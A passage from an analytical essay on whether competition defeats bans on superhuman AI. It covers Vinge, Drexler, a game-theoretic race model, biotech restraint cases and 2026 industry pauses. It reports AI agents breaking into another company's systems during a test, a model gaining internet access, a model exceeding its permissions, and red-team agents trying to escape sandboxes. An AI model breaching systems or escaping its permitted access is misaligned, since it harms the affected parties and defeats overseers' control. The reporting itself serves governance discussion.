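Vinge thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but he saw two problems with it. The first was where to draw the line. Making nuclear weapons requires particular isotopes of rare metals, which sets it apart from other activities. But ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to stop.

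Drexler's second problem was inspection. Reactors are large, but software is intangible, and he asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. This worry depends on the assumption that a breakthrough would need little equipment. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s have needed enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a basement. Even if inspectors could find the data centres, it would still be difficult to draw a line between useful and dangerous software, because the same data centre can train a medical program or a dangerous one.

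Drexler also rejected using force. One power would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons and then watch the whole world forever. Others would also have to trust it not to do the forbidden research itself.

So far, he sounds even more pessimistic than Vinge. He also objected to the opposite policy, in which the democracies raced ahead in secret. Too many people would have to keep the secret for too many years, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. A balance of power would not last either, since "a lag of a single day could be fatal" once one side had advanced AI or fast self-copying machines.

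Drexler found international cooperation "somewhat more practical than it may sound". An agreement to develop the technology jointly would create projects for scientists, whereas an arms-control treaty cancels them. Americans and Soviets had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Drexler also observed that to verify a ban, each side would need its experts constantly inside the other's laboratories. Rivals who could manage that would already be about as close as partners in a joint project. This makes a strict ban look very demanding, but if the ban proved unworkable, the trust it required could be put to another use.

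His own plan was for the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution" and use the time to develop what he called active shields, automated defences designed to protect without threatening anyone. He wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay", so that the defences would be ready before the threats arrived.

### Preventing and delaying

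Vinge's paragraph does not distinguish Drexler's delay from a permanent ban. Vinge wrote that progress "toward the goal would continue", but it could continue at half the speed. His claim that the Singularity *will* happen if it can includes no date. A ban that moved the event from 2030 to 2100 would make his forecast wrong without contradicting his claim that the event is inevitable.

If a ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. It would eventually collapse, so it could not prevent superhuman intelligence forever. But it would last fifty years on average, which would be a remarkable success for anyone who wanted time to prepare.

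How much a delay helps depends on what people do with the time. If a machine built today had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and each year of safety research cut the remaining risk by a tenth, waiting ten years would reduce it to about 7%. If safety research stopped along with everything else, waiting would only postpone the same 20% risk. A ban that slowed careful developers more than careless ones could leave everyone worse off, as Drexler feared.

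The objection that someone else will get the technology first is a good one against a ban that only some countries obey, but weaker against a ban that slows all the leading countries, even if somebody eventually breaks it.

Vinge was a little more open to a world without the Singularity in 1998. The novelist David Brin had suggested three possible futures, the last of which was a retreat into a more traditional society that discouraged this kind of exploration. Vinge said that this resembled Stent's golden age and would probably have its ups and downs, including fallen civilisations. He did not argue that competition made it impossible. This was not a retraction, because he had warned readers that his scenarios were not consistent with one another. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) said there were "very good arguments" that banning forms of research was "an exercise in futility", though his slides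 do not list them.

### What a race does to precautions

If competition does defeat every ban, it matters how careful the competitors are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this with a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first AI. They assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful and that teams could move faster by skimping on safety.

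The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. The model picks it at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they do not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- µ is the largest possible capability, and measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

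Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

µ matters because a team that drops all its precautions adds at most 1 to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 100, that will rarely change who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, a small cut in safety can outweigh any difference in capability.

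Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They did this for three cases that differ in what the teams know.

In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so the benefit is ε*se*/µ. The cost is that it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous. That costs ε/*n*. The two balance when

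*s* = µ/(*en*),

unless this is greater than 1, in which case the teams take full precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is smaller. Weak teams choose low safety levels because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

In the third case, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to accept a safety level of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff if it wins. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more careful.

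Putting some numbers into the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity or when skill matters less. Having more teams usually makes it more likely too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

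More surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest case, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to gamble.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and there is no evidence that real AI projects are that dangerous. The teams also choose only once, whereas real developers can react to near misses. More importantly for Vinge's claim, the model's teams have to build. Because the model assumes there is no ban, it does not support the idea that competition defeats bans.

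Armstrong and colleagues' model shows that an unavoidable race could be less dangerous in some forms than in others. With two teams and µ at 1, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 50% to zero when the teams know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. These are all initial conditions in Vinge's sense, and people could change them without giving up the technology.

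The model creates a problem for verification. In the two-state game, inspections help keep both sides from building, but they also show inspectors how capable a laboratory is. If the agreement then breaks down, that knowledge could make the race more dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

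### Vinge's arms race

Vinge had described the worst version of such a race fifteen years earlier. Sandberg had suggested in 1998 that wars and other physical disasters would do little to slow technology. Vinge agreed, but he feared that people would look back on the 1990s as a short, "blissfully ignorant" pause before much smaller groups could use weapons of mass destruction. He thought a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments.

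Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build a "super-intellect", each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology. The race would come down to its final hours, in which "very big chances are taken". He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

The states in this story face the payoffs in the first column of the table, or believe they do. Each fears the other and hardly thinks about the machine. If they feared the machine as much as Vinge did, they would have a reason to stop. His most frightening example of competition therefore depends on governments that do not understand the threat, so it poorly illustrates his claim about governments that do.

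It fits the race model much better. With two teams, maximum enmity, full knowledge of each other's capabilities and µ at only 0.1, the probability of disaster is about 97%. Spying adds little here, because the risk would be 95% even if neither side knew anything. When skill matters more, spying can have a much larger effect, raising the risk from zero to 42% at µ = 2.

By 2005, an arms race was only one of the ways Vinge imagined a hard takeoff starting. He now described a hard takeoff as a transition that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and has no obvious warning signs. In another of his stories, it began as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment", and in a third it began as a marketing success, perhaps by accident. A treaty between armies would not prevent either of these. They show the weakness of a partial ban more clearly than the arms race does, because the people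 in them cause the Singularity without trying to.

On the same slides, Vinge wrote that there were many reasons for hope if the Singularity came as a soft takeoff, but that it was very difficult "to muster optimism" about a hard takeoff.

### "Good" and "inevitable"

Some of the 1998 commenters did not regret that bans would fail. Yudkowsky had argued, in Vinge's summary, that the Singularity was good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wrote that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" and that this made him suspicious of his own judgement. He observed that the pairing of a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time" had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. He added that sometimes both claims are true, and advised people to watch events and compare them with the scenarios they had imagined.

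His warning is sensible, because people have less reason to look for ways to avoid an outcome if they believe it is good, and less reason to ask whether it is good if they believe it is inevitable.

The inevitability claim can do harm even when people expect the outcome to be bad. In the second game, with a loss of 2, a government refrains if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to refrain. If an essay convinces it that competition makes the technology inevitable, and its estimate falls to 40%, it will build. The same essay may also persuade its rival. Both would then build because they believed the claim, and the result would seem to confirm it.

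Vinge may still have been right. If the rival was going to build the technology anyway, the essay was only a correct warning. But when either of two outcomes would be stable, predicting one can help bring it about, so the prediction needs better evidence than a remark about human nature.

### Vinge's advice

Because Vinge thought bans would fail, he advised people to shape the initial conditions of the Singularity, and especially to pursue intelligence amplification. Competition would encourage this policy, because a country benefits immediately from improving its interfaces and networks, whereas giving up AI is a sacrifice.

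In 1993 Vinge wanted researchers to treat work on networks and interfaces as being as profound as AI. He did not ask for less AI research, because he expected each field to help the other. In art, he wanted people and computers to merge their abilities more fully than they did with labour-saving tools. In decision support, he thought users should guide the program as much as it informed them. He also wanted software that would act as a kind of "Rules of Order" for teams, so that members could contribute their knowledge without their egos getting in the way. He noted that in politics the same software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

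In 2005 Vinge explained how this might lead to a soft takeoff. Amplified researchers might keep up with events as they approached the runaway. That might not slow the transition, but it could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control". The Internet could also let very large numbers of people follow developments and offer advice.

Competition may not leave room for Vinge's advice to pursue amplification. If rivals always choose the fastest route, they will drop the human partner as soon as a machine does better alone. The advice works only while amplification is competitive, or if enough people agree to accept some delay. Such an agreement would be close to the collective restraint that he thought impossible.

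Amplifying human intelligence was not clearly safer either, as Vinge had admitted in 1993. In 1998 he told the mailing list that it might develop slowly and then turn out to be explosive. By 2005 he was quoting his friend Mike Gannis, who shared his worry about the violent instincts that humans evolved with. Gannis said he would trust only one person to go first if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, and patted his own chest to show he meant himself.

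Vinge suggested two ways to reduce this danger. Nobody could ban secret military research on amplification, so governments should strongly encourage public research. And as many people as possible should benefit from it, because humanity as a whole was already a "greater-than-human source of wisdom".

This is almost the opposite of Drexler's plan for the democracies to keep a comfortable lead. The race model gives some support to both. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between the leader and its rivals and *e* is the enmity between them. Drexler wanted a larger gap, which would give the leader more room for caution. Sharing the benefits widely could lower the enmity, but it would probably narrow the gap as well. If it halved both, the leader's safety level would not change.

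## Has competition defeated restraint in practice?

Vinge cited no historical cases for his claim that competition defeats every ban. Some already existed in 1993, and there have been more since, including a year of attempts to slow down AI itself. They involve three kinds of restraint:

- In a temporary pause, one company or laboratory stops some of its work and can start again when it chooses.
- In coordinated slowing, rivals go slower together, either by agreement or because a law makes them.
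- In a durable prohibition, a law or treaty forbids a technology to everyone, with no end date.

Vinge's claim is about whether a prohibition can last. A company that stops for two weeks, or one that refuses to stop, is only indirect evidence for or against it, because these cases show how strong competitive pressure is when no prohibition binds the competitors.

### Four cases from biology

Biologists and governments have tried to refrain from several things that somebody could have done. The numbers of capable actors in this table are rough guesses.

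| | Advantage forgone | Who could have done it | How a violation could come to light | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | A few months' lead in a new field | A few dozen laboratories | Publications, gossip among colleagues | Seven months, until a conference replaced the moratorium with rules |
| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful use to states that had nuclear ones | Dozens of states | Accidents and defectors, since the treaty has no inspections | The United States has kept to it, but the Soviet Union never did |
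| Cloning a human baby | A child with the genes of one existing person | Dozens of well-equipped clinics | A DNA test of the child | Nearly thirty years so far |
| Editing genes a child will pass on | Protection from some diseases, perhaps enhancement later | Hundreds of clinics | Trial registries, colleagues, DNA tests | About three years, then one known violator |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American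 government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, after the feared accidents did not happen.

This shows that ambitious people can stop competing for a while, but it was an easy case because the scientists relied on the same journals and funders and knew that the question would soon be reconsidered at a meeting. The prospect of commercial rewards made them less patient. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet approved for the purpose. The researchers said they had destroyed the results and started again. The public learned about the unapproved use from a journalist.

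The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better test of Vinge's claim because it was meant to be permanent and to bind rival states. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the Soviet programme.

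Outsiders took a long time to prove this. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The British and Americans learned the size of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty came into force. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

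So the treaty failed in the way Vinge would expect. But his argument also implies that the other side must then join in, and the United States did not restart its own programme, even though its officials spent the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. They presumably thought a Soviet lead in anthrax would be of little use. If so, American restraint is weak evidence about how states would treat a technology that would decide who runs the world.

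Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, though the United States has no federal ban. In 2002 a company called Clonaid claimed a birth but never produced any evidence. Chinese researchers brought the method closer to humans in 2018, when they used it to clone two monkeys. Still, nobody has publicly shown a cloned person. The bans are only part of the reason. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, few parents want a clone, and a clinic that produced a deformed child would be ruined.

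Gene editing had a more obvious use. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had started one, having tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV. Their parents could have avoided passing on the father's infection by other means. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and said nothing in public. A journalist found his entry in a trial registry just before the announcement.

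He Jiankui is the "someone else" in Vinge's argument. One person with modest resources broke a norm that nearly everyone else respected. The aftermath fits the argument less well. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China added a ban to its criminal law. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. A Russian biologist who had announced similar plans did not carry them out. By late 2025, however, American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing, so this restraint may not last.

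If one person breaks the rule in either of the two reproductive cases, one family is affected and everybody else can go on obeying it. In Vinge's argument, however, a single violation of a rule against building superhuman intelligence would make the rule fail for everyone.

### Did anyone want these things badly enough?

Scholars have collected many more cases. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states and companies have often delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. Nuclear weapons are a partial example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although many others could afford them.

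Maas's point is a good reason not to accept "this is inevitable" without question, but it is harder to say how many of the cases show restraint. People may leave a technology unbuilt because it doesn't work, costs too much or has a better substitute. Early electric cars, for instance, had bad batteries, so restraint isn't needed to explain their failure. A case tests Vinge's claim only if somebody could have built the technology, expected to gain from it, and refrained.

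In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. For example, American regulators effectively stopped human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Grace thought that people who feared a machine would seize control of the world had been oddly quick to consider building a safer one first and slow to consider not building it.

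The vaccine was valuable, so the example counters the claim that people never give up large benefits. But it doesn't answer Vinge's narrower point about advantages over rivals, because a country without the vaccine doesn't become weaker when its neighbour gets one. Nuclear weapons do give such an advantage, and the record of restraint there is mixed. Inspections, alliances and threats have kept most countries from building them. They did not stop the first country, which built the bomb partly because it feared Germany would, and they have not persuaded the leading powers to give it up.

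Some of Grace's readers agreed that a slowdown was possible but doubted that it was wise. If people stop training AI systems while chips keep improving, unused computing power builds up, and whoever resumes training could then advance very suddenly. In Vinge's terms, a badly designed pause might turn a soft takeoff into a hard one. The objection is weaker if the pause also limits chips, or if researchers use the time to learn to make AI systems safe. Other readers complained that "slowing down" covered too many measures, from extra testing to an outright ban, for anyone to support or oppose them all.

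### Companies that pause alone

Before 2026, the leading AI companies had mostly ignored requests to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched his own AI company a few months later.

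Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had gone further than its rivals in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to pause training if its models became more powerful than its safety procedures could handle. It withdrew that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company would no longer hold back a dangerous model if it believed it had no lead over its rivals, or if a rival had already released something similar.

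Anthropic's reasoning is almost word for word Vinge's. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

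Anthropic had another reason, unrelated to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British research institute, explains that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the promise had never been as firm as people thought. Anthropic had always been free to revise it, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

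A rule to pause only when ahead fails if two companies adopt it and each thinks the other is level, because neither would pause. The rule works only while one company is clearly ahead, knows it, and is willing to give up its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has the appendix on competitors.

Yet companies did pause that year. OpenAI did so after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI admitted to significant costs and delays. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed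 to run the models it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

In September OpenAI stopped again after a research model got limited access to the internet, this time halting both training and internal use of its most capable models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, it used the 11-day pause to have teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the repairs.

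In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Declining to release a model is a smaller step than declining to build it, since the company still has the model.

Pausing to repair a fault that threatens the company itself is compatible with everything Vinge wrote, and OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and angry customers. The two pauses also added up to only 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and covered only part of the company's work. They still put OpenAI at some disadvantage while its rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the second pause began, and a company that thought only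 about its competitive position would have hurried back.

Anthropic's delay in November is the better counterexample, since by its own account nothing had gone wrong. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of the lead over the nearest rival if that lead is three months, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese companies.

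Nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see the new one. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, however, because it had mentioned it in its share prospectus in October, and false statements there are illegal. The delay was also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, although Amodei said this would make up only some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers did, however, move from making models more capable to making them safer.

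METR, which measures AI capabilities, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if a pause like this stopped all improvement for six weeks in a year, the other 46 weeks would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic would still advance about 77% further than it had in the previous 52 weeks.

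The shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

### Rivals who want to slow down together

Many people in the industry think that individual companies can do little more on their own, and that rivals would have to slow down at the same time. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses how limited their request was. They wanted the American government to support international work on such tools, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signatories were blunter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as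 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and eventually cooperation between countries. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join in. ETV Bharat reported that month that he implied the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

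Endorsing a slower pace is easy. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and the president as obstacles to an actual slowdown. They also noted that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked. By the end of the month, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, notes that eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

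It helps to compare this with a worked-out plan. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses the relevant work.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
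5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety standards.

OpenAI did roughly what the plan asks of a developer whose own model fails. Nobody is known to have taken the third step, which would turn a pause into coordinated slowing. When OpenAI paused in September, its rivals kept working. Anthropic had stopped some risky training for several weeks that summer, but it announced this as a response to its own problems.

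Companies also cannot easily agree to hold back products, because competition law generally forbids such agreements. This is one reason they turned to the government. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the probability of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on how people build it. He wanted laws on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and wanted the government to be able to block models that were too dangerous.

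The proposal that bears most directly on Vinge is Amodei's suggestion that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would meanwhile try a voluntary 14-day wait, which does not apply to safety research.

A wait like this would hardly affect a slow process, but it would limit the speed of a fast one. If a company needs 180 days to produce each generation of models, adding 60 days cuts its pace by a quarter. If AI eventually did the same work in three days, the wait would cut the pace by about 95%. However capable the models became, a company could produce at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. A law requiring the wait would therefore rule out a hard takeoff, as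 long as it covered every competing company, they all obeyed it, and each step needed a new model.

OpenAI's leaders published a memo on the same day. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. This is unusual for competitors, who would normally be expected to seek rules on each other. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought that was happening here. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the fixed costs and small ones could not. He may be right about the costs, but a limit on the most advanced models falls mainly on the companies that build them.

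Amodei still opposed a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this leaves open the most important question, whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if everyone, including China, took part. If he would, only competition stands in the way. Mowshowitz suspected that he would not, which would mean that he wants the technology for its own sake and that competition is not really his reason for building it.

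RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave the best short defence of Anthropic's position. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and 60% of the time if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%. If it quits, the chance falls to 60%. The argument is valid, but any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it. Most companies do trust themselves more, and at least some of them must be wrong.

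### What governments have been willing to do

A lasting ban would have to come from governments, and none has tried one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, but no government adopted the proposal.

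The American government moved in the opposite direction. In late September 2026, around the time of the summit described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, while President Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump did not deny that AI had dangers. According to Interfax-Ukraine's report on the summit (2026), he described it as almost entirely good, with a few bad elements that needed care.

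The two governments did agree on some things. They plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, then decide how serious one must be before it tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought these modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says the presidents also agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

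Neither agreement restrains development. A hotline lets governments talk about an accident, and a rule about military decisions limits how they use a machine they already have. Bessent said that the competition for supremacy would continue. Still, a country that later wanted to verify a slowdown would need incident reports and officials who know each other, and the hotline could provide both.

The United States has also been slowing its rival without an agreement, by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. On 16 November it tightened the rules again, including those for renting computing power abroad. Whether Vinge's "someone else" gets there first depends on how fast they can go, and a government that controls the supply of chips can slow them down. But the United States might not use the extra time for caution, since Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their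 lead.

### Two ways to read the record

Someone who agrees with Vinge can point to what the heads of the leading AI companies believe. They know the argument for danger and have publicly endorsed it. Amodei has said that the chance of things going very badly is around 25%. They control the work and nobody forces them to continue, but they do, and the reason they give is that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. Vinge made this point in 1993 as a remark about human nature, and by 2026 one of the leading companies had written it into its safety policy.

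The older cases also support this reading. Restraint lasted where the forbidden technology was of little use against a rival, as with cloning babies. A treaty signed by almost everyone failed from the start where a great power thought it had something to gain and nobody could inspect its work, as with Soviet biological weapons. Superhuman intelligence would promise a far greater advantage than anthrax and would be at least as hard to define in a treaty.

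The best case against Vinge starts from his claim that even governments in deadly fear would fail to stop the technology. That claim has not been tested. A president who considers AI almost entirely good is not in deadly fear, and competition isn't needed to explain why he refuses to restrain it. No country has banned superhuman intelligence, so competition has not defeated a ban on it. Restraint has failed so far because governments have not been persuaded, and an election or an accident might change that.

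On this reading, the companies' behaviour is also encouraging. Vinge's premises suggest that competitors will hide their fears and resist limits. In 2026, several companies stopped work even though others continued, and then asked for laws that would bind themselves. Inspectors would have an easier job than they had with biological weapons, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models. Vinge could not have anticipated this in 1993, since he expected the danger to come from almost anywhere.

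I think the evidence partly supports Vinge about single companies. They will stop for weeks, sometimes to their real disadvantage, but none has been willing to fall behind permanently. There is little evidence on coordinated slowing because rivals have agreed on the idea but have not yet done it. There is no direct evidence on lasting prohibition of something this valuable, and the biological cases are too different to settle the question.

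Only a binding law would properly test Vinge's claim. If Congress imposed Amodei's waiting period and a Chinese company used the time to overtake its American rivals, that would be the first clear example supporting it.

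## What did later arguments about machine goals add?

In 1993 Vinge wrote almost nothing about what a superhuman machine would try to achieve. Two people who commented on his ideas in 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, did write about this, but neither used it to argue that such a machine would be dangerous.

Bostrom argued that people would create the first superintelligences and so should be able to influence their values. Those values would then determine what the world looked like, because a superintelligence would have the technology to impose them. He called this the track hypothesis. Each value that influential people were likely to hold at the time defined a track, and once events were on a track, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange matter to contain as much of that value as possible. Predicting the world after the Singularity would therefore mainly require studying the people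 who would build the machine.

He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches", but he could hardly imagine why anybody would build one. He accepted that a superintelligence might get values its makers had not intended, but wrote that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made". He also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would revolt and choose a worthier goal, because he thought the tendency to do so was at most a fact about human psychology.

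Bostrom therefore already thought that a machine's values could be strange, would stay the same and would determine the outcome, but he expected people to get them right. Much of the later case for danger is that people could easily make a serious mistake in choosing those values.

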